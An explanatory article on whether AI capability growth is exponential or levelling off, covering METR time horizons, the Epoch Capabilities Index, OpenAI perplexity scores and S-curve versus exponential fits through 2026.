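# Will AI progress continue or level off? Exponential growth, plateaus and what a stagnation forecast requires

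## What it means for AI progress to be exponential or to level off

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the change over time in what AI systems can do. Most recent progress has come from large language models, programs that learn to predict text from huge amounts of data and that developers then train to answer questions, write software and work on a computer. In 2019 a leading model, GPT-2, could do software tasks that take a skilled person about two seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 another model, o3, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person nearly two hours.

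People disagree about whether AI progress will continue. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes a very wide range of outcomes as plausible for 2030, from a plateau near the level of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass human beings. It doesn't assign probabilities to any of them. People disagree partly about facts concerning chips, data and research, and partly because the meanings of "exponential", "slowing" and "plateau" depend on what is measured and the scale of the graph.

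### Shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period (10, 20, 30, 40, 50), while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor (10, 20, 40, 80, 160). The time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double is called its doubling time, which is one period in this example. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line.

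An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) starts out nearly exponential, then slows and flattens at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, one such curve runs 3, 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 89, 94, 97. The early values almost double each time, so someone who had seen only the first three could easily mistake them for exponential growth. The gains per period grow until the curve reaches 50, its inflection point, and shrink after that.

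A slowdown means capability keeps rising, but at a clearly lower rate than before. Suppose a quantity measured once a year goes 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 120, 180, 270. Its yearly growth factor has dropped from 2 to 1.5, which is a slowdown in percentage terms, but the yearly gains are still getting bigger, from 40 to 60 to 90. A plateau is a period in which measured capability barely rises, as in 80, 81, 81, 82.

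### Inputs and outputs

Each of these shapes can describe either the inputs to AI or its output. The inputs are computing power ("compute"), data, money and research effort, and the output is capability. The frontier is the set of the most capable systems at a given date.

The inputs to AI progress are easier to measure than the results. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on computing hardware grows by about 2.5, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same capability by a factor of about 3. Multiplying these gives about 11, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The report treats every factor as considerably uncertain.

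The inputs have grown exponentially, but that doesn't mean capability has. A company can double its spending each year and get the same improvement each time, or a smaller one. To find out which, we need to measure capability, but it has no natural unit like operations for computation or dollars for money. Most of the current debate relies on two constructed measures.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

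Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), while one of the longest, speeding up a financial backtesting tool by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes about eight hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, falling back on researchers' estimates for 21 of them. Then they ran each AI system about eight times on every task, marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

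P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so the 50% point is the task length at which the fitted curve gives a 50% chance of success.

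Suppose a model's horizon is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, using natural logarithms. On the curve, the model then has a 50% chance of completing one-hour tasks, 80% for 12-minute tasks and 20% for five-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is about the gap Kwa and colleagues found in real models.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The even odds of success describe tasks of that length as a group, not each individual task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results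 on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than an expert who already knows the code.

The individual values are rough. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. The slope of the trend, which shows growth, is more reliable than any single value because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models in the same direction. But this doesn't help at the top of the range, where METR now warns that its tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours.

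### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI measures progress using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark tracks long trends poorly because early models score near zero and, a few years or sometimes a few months later, the best models score near 100%, after which it can't distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to data that Epoch keeps up to date.

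The stitching works through overlap. Suppose that model A has taken an easy test and a medium one, and model B the medium test and a hard one. Their results on the medium test place A and B relative to each other, and B's score on the hard test then shows how hard that test is, even for A, which never took it. With many models and tests, a computer can search for the set of abilities and difficulties that best reproduces all the known scores. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The formula is:

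expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. C is a latent ability, which can't be observed directly and is inferred from scores, much as general ability is inferred from answers on an IQ test. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

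Benchmarks differ a lot in how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model must gain about 35 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in models would therefore look much more sudden in raw ARC-AGI scores than in raw WeirdML scores.

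The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 in their units. Epoch now sets it at 150 and Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, purely for convenience. It is therefore meaningless to say that a model with an ECI of 150 is 15% more capable than one at 130, though one can compare the sizes of two gaps.

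The method also represents all of a model's skills with one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real models aren't this simple and say they chose the assumption for simplicity. It works tolerably well, since on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the single number accounted for about 71% of the variation on average. The prediction errors are also informative. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

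### The same progress on different axes

The frontier ECI rises roughly in a straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially. Both trends can be accurate because Epoch's formula has capability, C, where METR's has the *logarithm* of the horizon, log h. If C and log h both rise in equal steps, h itself multiplies by a constant factor at each step.

Ho and colleagues checked the link on models that have both measurements. They found that time horizon ≈ exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which this formula converts into horizons about 7.6 times longer each year, a doubling every four months or so. In today's ECI units the exchange rate was about 5 points per doubling when the index launched, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. With invented starting values, it works out like this:

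| ECI | Gain in points | Time horizon | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | | 15 min | |
| 135 | 5 | 30 min | 15 |
| 140 | 5 | 60 min | 30 |
| 145 | 5 | 120 min | 60 |
| 150 | 5 | 240 min | 120 |

The same progress can seem to level off when plotted on a different measure. *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) builds on a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and treats a long task as a string of subtasks. If a system fails at each subtask with probability p, it completes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 2%, it has a 50% chance of completing about 34 subtasks in a row. At 1% the number is about 69, and at 0.5% about 138. Each halving of the failure rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon, the number of subtasks the system can complete at those odds. Over the same range, success per subtask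 rises only from 98% to 99% to 99.5%, so a plot of it would appear to level off near 100%.

It isn't clear which axis is the right one for plotting AI progress. METR fits an exponential to its horizon data because it describes them far better than a straight line does, but that finding is only about horizons. Epoch intends the ECI to be linear, so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Usefulness may not follow either measure. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work one can automate, partly because the remaining failures get more complicated and take more human labour to fix.

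Some features of a trend stay the same when the scale changes. If one model ranks above another on the ECI, converting the scale won't reverse their order. A complete halt is flat on every scale, and a sudden bend stays a bend. But gradual curvature depends on the scale, and so does whether a trend "barely rises", as the subtask example shows. A claim that progress is exponential, or that it has nearly levelled off, is therefore incomplete without a stated measure.

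### Logarithmic returns

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly compute and data. This view of how inputs relate to outputs is common among developers. If each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of capability, then resources of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 give capability of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If resources grow tenfold every year, capability grows by one unit every year, so exponential growth in inputs produces linear growth in output.

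These returns diminish steeply but have no ceiling. Sourbut expects growth in training compute to drop from perhaps tenfold a year to about fourfold, and eventually to the roughly 1.5-fold that better hardware alone provides. With logarithmic returns, and everything else equal, yearly progress would fall from 1 unit to 0.6 and then to 0.18, so improvements that used to take a year would take more than five. By the definitions here, that is a severe slowdown, though many people would call it a plateau.

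Altman's rule is a rule of thumb, and his company raises money on the strength of it. It names no unit of intelligence, so whether progress looks exponential still depends on the measure chosen. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grew about tenfold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that time horizons grew about 7.6-fold a year. On these rough figures, time horizons grew almost in proportion to effective compute, while the capability score grew with the logarithm of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in compute brings linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between.

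The rule could also fail. Hobbs and colleagues stress that scaling laws, which relate performance to model size, data and compute, are patterns in past data and don't guarantee that more scale will keep giving useful gains. They report an argument that current systems rely mainly on sophisticated memorisation, in which case capability might reach a ceiling that more resources can't raise. Other researchers dispute that the systems work this way.

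### What a stagnation forecast claims

The stagnation thesis is the forecast that frontier capability as a whole will reach a lasting plateau within a stated period. Hobbs and colleagues published a version of it in "Progress Stalls", one of their scenarios, in which progress at the frontier largely halts and the most advanced systems of 2030 can do roughly what those of late 2025 could. Businesses in that scenario continue to adopt AI and build products with it. Falling prices or wider use don't count against the thesis, because it concerns frontier capability.

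Such a forecast can be tested only if it includes a measure, a threshold and dates, which "AI will hit a wall" does not. A testable version is "The frontier ECI will rise by less than 5 points between the start of 2028 and the end of 2030." At the exchange rate above, that would mean less than one doubling of the time horizon in three years.

When people say that AI progress has started to level off, they usually mean one of three things: a particular method has stopped producing gains, overall progress has slowed, or overall progress has stopped. The method might be pretraining, the broad first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If pretraining stopped producing gains, progress at the frontier would slow only if no other method made up the difference. A slowdown becomes stagnation only if the rate of progress keeps falling until it is close to zero. The OECD paper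 has separate scenarios for "Progress Slows" and "Progress Stalls". In "Progress Slows", AI systems in 2030 can handle well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, and they are still improving. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and has no separate category for a halt.

Sourbut accepts only the two weaker claims. He thinks that the era of relying mostly on pretraining is over and that time horizons will soon grow less steeply, but he doesn't expect progress to stop. Evidence that pretraining has run short of text would support his view but would be only weak evidence that progress will stagnate. A new model that beats all earlier ones shows that progress hasn't stopped, even if he is right about the slowdown.

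## How the main measures of capability have moved since 2019

Since 2019, developers have kept releasing models that beat all earlier ones, but how fast frontier capability has risen is harder to establish. Time horizons and the ECI both show faster growth from 2024 onwards. A third measure, which OpenAI made public in November 2026, barely moved for most of that time and then improved sharply. Many of the tests behind these numbers have also become too easy for the best models.

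### Time horizons

The table gives 50% time horizons for some leading models. The last column matters because METR has changed its tasks and calculations over time.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | April 2026 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | January 2026 |
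| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | May 2026 |

The 2025 value comes from Kwa and colleagues. The January values come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) revised the measure. The two April values come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last value comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

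Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, which is a little more than tripling each year. METR repeated the calculation with newer models in January 2026 and found a slightly shorter doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models from 2023 onwards and 89 days for models from 2024 onwards. At 89 days per doubling, horizons grow about seventeenfold a year.

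Other analyses of METR's data also show growth speeding up, but by less. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to October 2024 and estimates the acceleration at only 40%. The 89-day figure is based on about two years of releases, so a few unusually strong models can change it a lot.

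METR's revisions also changed the estimated horizons of individual models. In January it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and it changed or dropped tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from a little over two hours to more than three and a half. Then in March METR corrected an error in its statistical modelling. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that this cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

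The January values in the table are therefore not directly comparable with the April and May ones. The table understates the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, because the earlier model's value predates the correction and is probably too high. The correction affects the doubling time much less. Two years contain about 8.2 doublings of 89 days each, and lowering the final value by 20% removes a third of one doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

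The times people take to complete tasks are another source of error, because METR treats them as exactly known even when they come from a few attempts or an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

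METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have probably grown faster than the published trend.

### When models outgrow the tests

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail, but according to Metavert only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Lee explains that once a model solves even the hardest tasks, the data no longer set an upper limit on its horizon. The 95% interval is 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview.

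Five tasks are too few to distinguish models at this level. Suppose three models have true horizons of 32, 64 and 128 hours. With the slope used earlier (β = 0.86), they would complete on average 3.2, 3.8 and 4.3 of five 16-hour tasks. The strongest model's horizon is four times the weakest one's, but on average it would complete only about one more task.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described even the expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated". The 80% horizon can be measured for longer because it is several times shorter than the 50% horizon. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80% horizon at about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR measures some models late and skips others for lack of capacity, so a missing value is not evidence that a model is strong or weak.

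In November 2026 METR published results from a broader set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and the skills that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review.

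By this account, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks extend the range of the measure, but the length of a task is uncertain if nobody has timed a person doing it.

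Ordinary benchmarks also tend to saturate, meaning that the best scores come close to the maximum, within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, took a little over one year. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model of that name, which was released in September 2026.

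The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43. Even so, the next model can gain at most two points, however much better it is.

The formula behind the ECI shows how this flattening arises. It happens soonest on benchmarks with steep curves, as Epoch AI notes. Take one as steep as ARC-AGI (13 points from 20% to 80%), with a difficulty of 150. If capability rises by exactly 14 points a year, the scores run like this:

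| Year | Capability (ECI) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 136 | 5% |
| 3 | 150 | 50% |
| 4 | 164 | 95% |
| 5 | 178 | 99.7% |

Capability grows at the same rate throughout, but someone who saw only the scores would report a standstill, then a breakthrough, then a plateau. On a benchmark whose scores rise as gradually as WeirdML's, the climb from 20% to 80% would take two and a half years instead of less than one.

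Whether a model has reached a test's maximum score can also depend on the set-up. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well systems find their way in unfamiliar environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says this score came from a set-up with context-management features designed by OpenAI. The same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for all developers, so the standard version can still measure considerable improvement.

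### The ECI

The ECI can go on rising after individual benchmarks have saturated, as long as harder ones replace them. These are some of its values, from tables by Epoch that differ by a few tenths between editions:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
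| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The newer rate is about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. The score rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. On this measure, the faster pace has continued through September 2026, with at most a slight further acceleration among publicly available models.

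Progress was less even around the change of pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, scored only 4 points above GPT-4, which was 15 months older. Six months later, OpenAI's o1 scored 12 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This training is largely reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's attempts and reinforces the better ones. The timing suggests that reasoning models caused much of the acceleration, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds a matching break in three of four measures.

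The ECI also gets less certain near the top. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, or from 2.5 points below the estimate to 4.4 above it. This asymmetry is expected when a model does so well on the available tests that they constrain its score less from above than from below.

Some people use capability indices to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. At 5 points per doubling, the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra equals 3.4 doublings, which would raise the horizon from three and a half hours to about 38. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, made a similar estimate from Anthropic's internal index and, as Naam reports, got 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. The agreement is weak support, since both estimates assume that the relationship between index points and horizon length fitted to shorter tasks still holds for longer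 ones.

### OpenAI's perplexity scores

Benchmarks and time horizons test finished products. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes a measure of what pretraining alone has achieved. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average surprise at the token that actually follows:

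log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tests on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The newest models score below 0.8, and one that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct next token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the 0.76 model.

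The scores fell unevenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large drop that began with GPT-5.3. A result from Microsoft fits the later part of the graph. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and reported a score of 0.819, which it called close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

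GPT-5 appeared in the middle of the flat stretch in perplexity. Its time horizon is about sixty times longer than GPT-4's, and its ECI is 24 points higher. OpenAI's progress had nearly stopped only on perplexity, but anyone who followed that measure alone would have concluded that it had nearly stopped altogether.

Perplexity is an incomplete measure of capability, mainly because, as OpenAI notes, reasoning at length before answering makes models much more capable but doesn't improve their perplexity. The measure leaves out whatever developers add after pretraining, and it doesn't correspond to any task that people want done. Different companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same text and the same tokenizer.

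The tokenizer may distort the comparison even among OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. Zvi mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 10% fewer tokens. An equally good model would then score 1.01 instead of 0.91, because it has the same total surprise over fewer tokens. This could hide real progress in the flat stretch. Toby Ord also suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Zvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

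Perplexity also has a floor, since no model can predict every token with certainty, and OpenAI doesn't know where it lies. If the floor were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable surprise. A later fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove about a fifth of what remained, with half the drop in score. OpenAI expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. It also expects new transformative capabilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, though it can't name them. The evidence is that new abilities appeared at earlier scores, but Zvi objects that perplexity and ability could improve together over time without one causing the other.

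### Smooth stretches, steps and gaps

METR's time-horizon series looks smooth on a logarithmic axis from 2019 to early 2026, apart from the bend around 2024. The ECI has also risen at a fairly even rate since GPT-5. Both curves follow the best result at each date, which hides some unevenness. They are also based mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and Naam finds far shorter horizons in company data on real research work.

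The clearest steps are in the ECI, when reasoning models arrived, and in perplexity, which dropped in 2026. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a large step on a graph needn't be an equally large step in ability.

It is less clear whether 2026 brought another step or a lasting change of pace. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, but he thinks its unreleased models rule that out. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

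The 50% time horizon can't show whether progress has plateaued or accelerated further, because METR's older tasks stopped giving reliable values in the spring of 2026. On those tasks, a model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 100-hour horizon would both be listed as "at least 16 hours".

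## Why an exponential and an early S-curve are hard to tell apart

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the early part of an S-curve would look almost the same. Telling the two apart takes either very precise measurements or data from well past the inflection point.

### The gap between the curves

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

h(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

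Here h(t) is the time horizon at date t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t0 is the date of the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling. Long before t0, the curve is almost the same as the pure exponential K × exp(r(t − t0)). To get from the exponential to the S-curve, one divides by 1 + exp(r(t − t0)). Three doubling times before the inflection point this divisor is 1 + 1/8, one doubling time before it is 1 + 1/2, and at the inflection point it is 2. With a ceiling of 1,600 minutes, the curves run like this:

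| Doubling times from the inflection point | Exponential | S-curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 200 min | 178 min | 11% |
| 2 before | 400 min | 320 min | 20% |
| 1 before | 800 min | 533 min | 33% |
| 0 | 1,600 min | 800 min | 50% |
| 1 after | 3,200 min | 1,067 min | 67% |
| 2 after | 6,400 min | 1,280 min | 80% |

The early gap is even harder to see in practice, because forecasters don't know the true exponential and have to fit one to the same data. An exponential that grows 1.73-fold per period instead of doubling comes within 3% of the first three S-curve values. The ceiling is just as hard to estimate, because making it ten times as high, with the same early growth, would only raise the first S-curve value from 178 to 198 minutes.

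These gaps are small compared with the measurement errors. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Suppose an exponential predicts 320 minutes and an S-curve one doubling time before its inflection point predicts 213. Both are inside the interval.

Estimates for several models give more information than an estimate for one, but some errors change the shape of the whole trend. In January 2026, for example, METR cut its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models were the same. The choice of analysis also matters, especially for the strongest models. METR (2026) found that reasonable ways of fitting the success curve gave 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the model's estimated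 horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is r × (1 − h/K), where r is the initial rate, h is the time horizon and K is the ceiling. The rate therefore falls as the horizon rises, and is half of r at the inflection point. The measured percentage growth of time horizons sped up around 2024, which a single logistic curve cannot produce.

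### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Kwa and colleagues considered an S-curve when they introduced the time horizon, and they put its inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used newer data and put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They took METR's horizons for 15 models that had been the best available at their release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and chose the logistic curve with the smallest mean squared error in minutes.

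That curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots shows that the first curve typically missed by very roughly 5 minutes and the exponential by 18.

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, in which a horizon is the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base ability comes from pretraining and other training that doesn't teach a model to reason at length. The reasoning term applies only to reasoning models, and the constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each part contributes. When both abilities follow S-curves, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. This model can account for the faster growth around 2024, because a new S-curve starts as the old one flattens. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of such staggered curves can keep growing rapidly until the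 last one levels off.

The two-part model had an error of 204 with S-curves, 512 with flexible curves called splines, and 2,875 with exponentials. The large error with exponentials isn't strong evidence against exponential growth. The two-part exponential model contains METR's simple exponential as a limiting case, in which reasoning contributes almost nothing, so it could have done at least about as well as METR's curve if Ge and colleagues had chosen its parameters to minimise this error. Its error is more than eight times that of METR's curve because they instead fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, and only afterwards compared the resulting horizons with METR's.

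Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair for this reason. They also warn that they tested the curves on the same 15 models they used to fit them, and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's curve. They haven't validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could sustain it. They argue that a plateau also deserves consideration, but they don't forecast one.

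### Minutes or logarithms

Fitting a curve to time horizons in minutes gives the last few models most of the influence over it. Suppose the curve predicts 2 minutes for a model whose measured horizon is 4 minutes, and 150 minutes for one whose measured horizon is 170. The errors in minutes are 2 and 20, so after squaring, the second counts 100 times as much as the first. If the errors are measured in doublings, they are 1 and 0.18, and after squaring, the first counts about 30 times as much.

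Because Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to horizons in minutes, the models of 2025 largely determined its shape. On METR's tasks at the time, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April, Grok 4 had 109 in July, GPT-5 had 138 in August and GPT-5.1 Codex Max had 173 in November. Plotted in minutes, these values rise roughly in a straight line, as the middle of an S-curve does. But they also fit an exponential with a doubling time of about eight months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven.

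The fit to older models is much worse than the small error suggests. The models released on either side of 6 June 2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes, so a logistic curve with its inflection point on that date has a ceiling of about 200 minutes. If the curve is steep enough to match the 2025 models, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than a minute in March 2023, while METR's estimate on those tasks was 5.4 minutes. This gap adds little to an error measured in minutes, but it amounts to more than two doublings.

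METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so a 50% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. This makes more sense than fitting the raw horizons, because they have grown from seconds to hours and their measurement errors are roughly proportional to their size. The drawback is that GPT-2 counts as much as GPT-5, although it may be less useful for predicting future progress.

Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps in the time horizon needn't be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR had assumed a straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time people need to do it. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead, and it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes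 to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A burst of growth in time horizons could come partly from models crossing an easy stretch. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's series has grown exponentially. Their estimates of the systems' underlying ability, once rescaled, give a graph almost identical to METR's. The steady line may track ability on these tasks better than it tracks task length.

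### How the fitted curve fared

New models soon passed the implied ceiling of about 200 minutes. METR's table of January 2026, published a week before the paper, already listed Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 289 minutes on the older tasks, but Ge and colleagues hadn't included this model. The interval for that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the estimate alone couldn't rule out the ceiling.

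Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. The comparison is less direct because METR had changed its tasks by then. But even if the ceiling rises by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did, it is only about 5.2 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 is above that even on the private tasks alone. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, even the low end of the interval, 8.5 hours, is above the raised ceiling.

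These results rule out a plateau near the fitted ceiling, but not an S-curve with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. Someone who refitted the curve after each release could keep predicting a nearby plateau for as long as the trend continued.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and METR's original series ended in May. Both projections were probably too low by May. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1 Codex Max gives a horizon of about six and a half hours in early July, or ten hours with the same 55% adjustment, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February.

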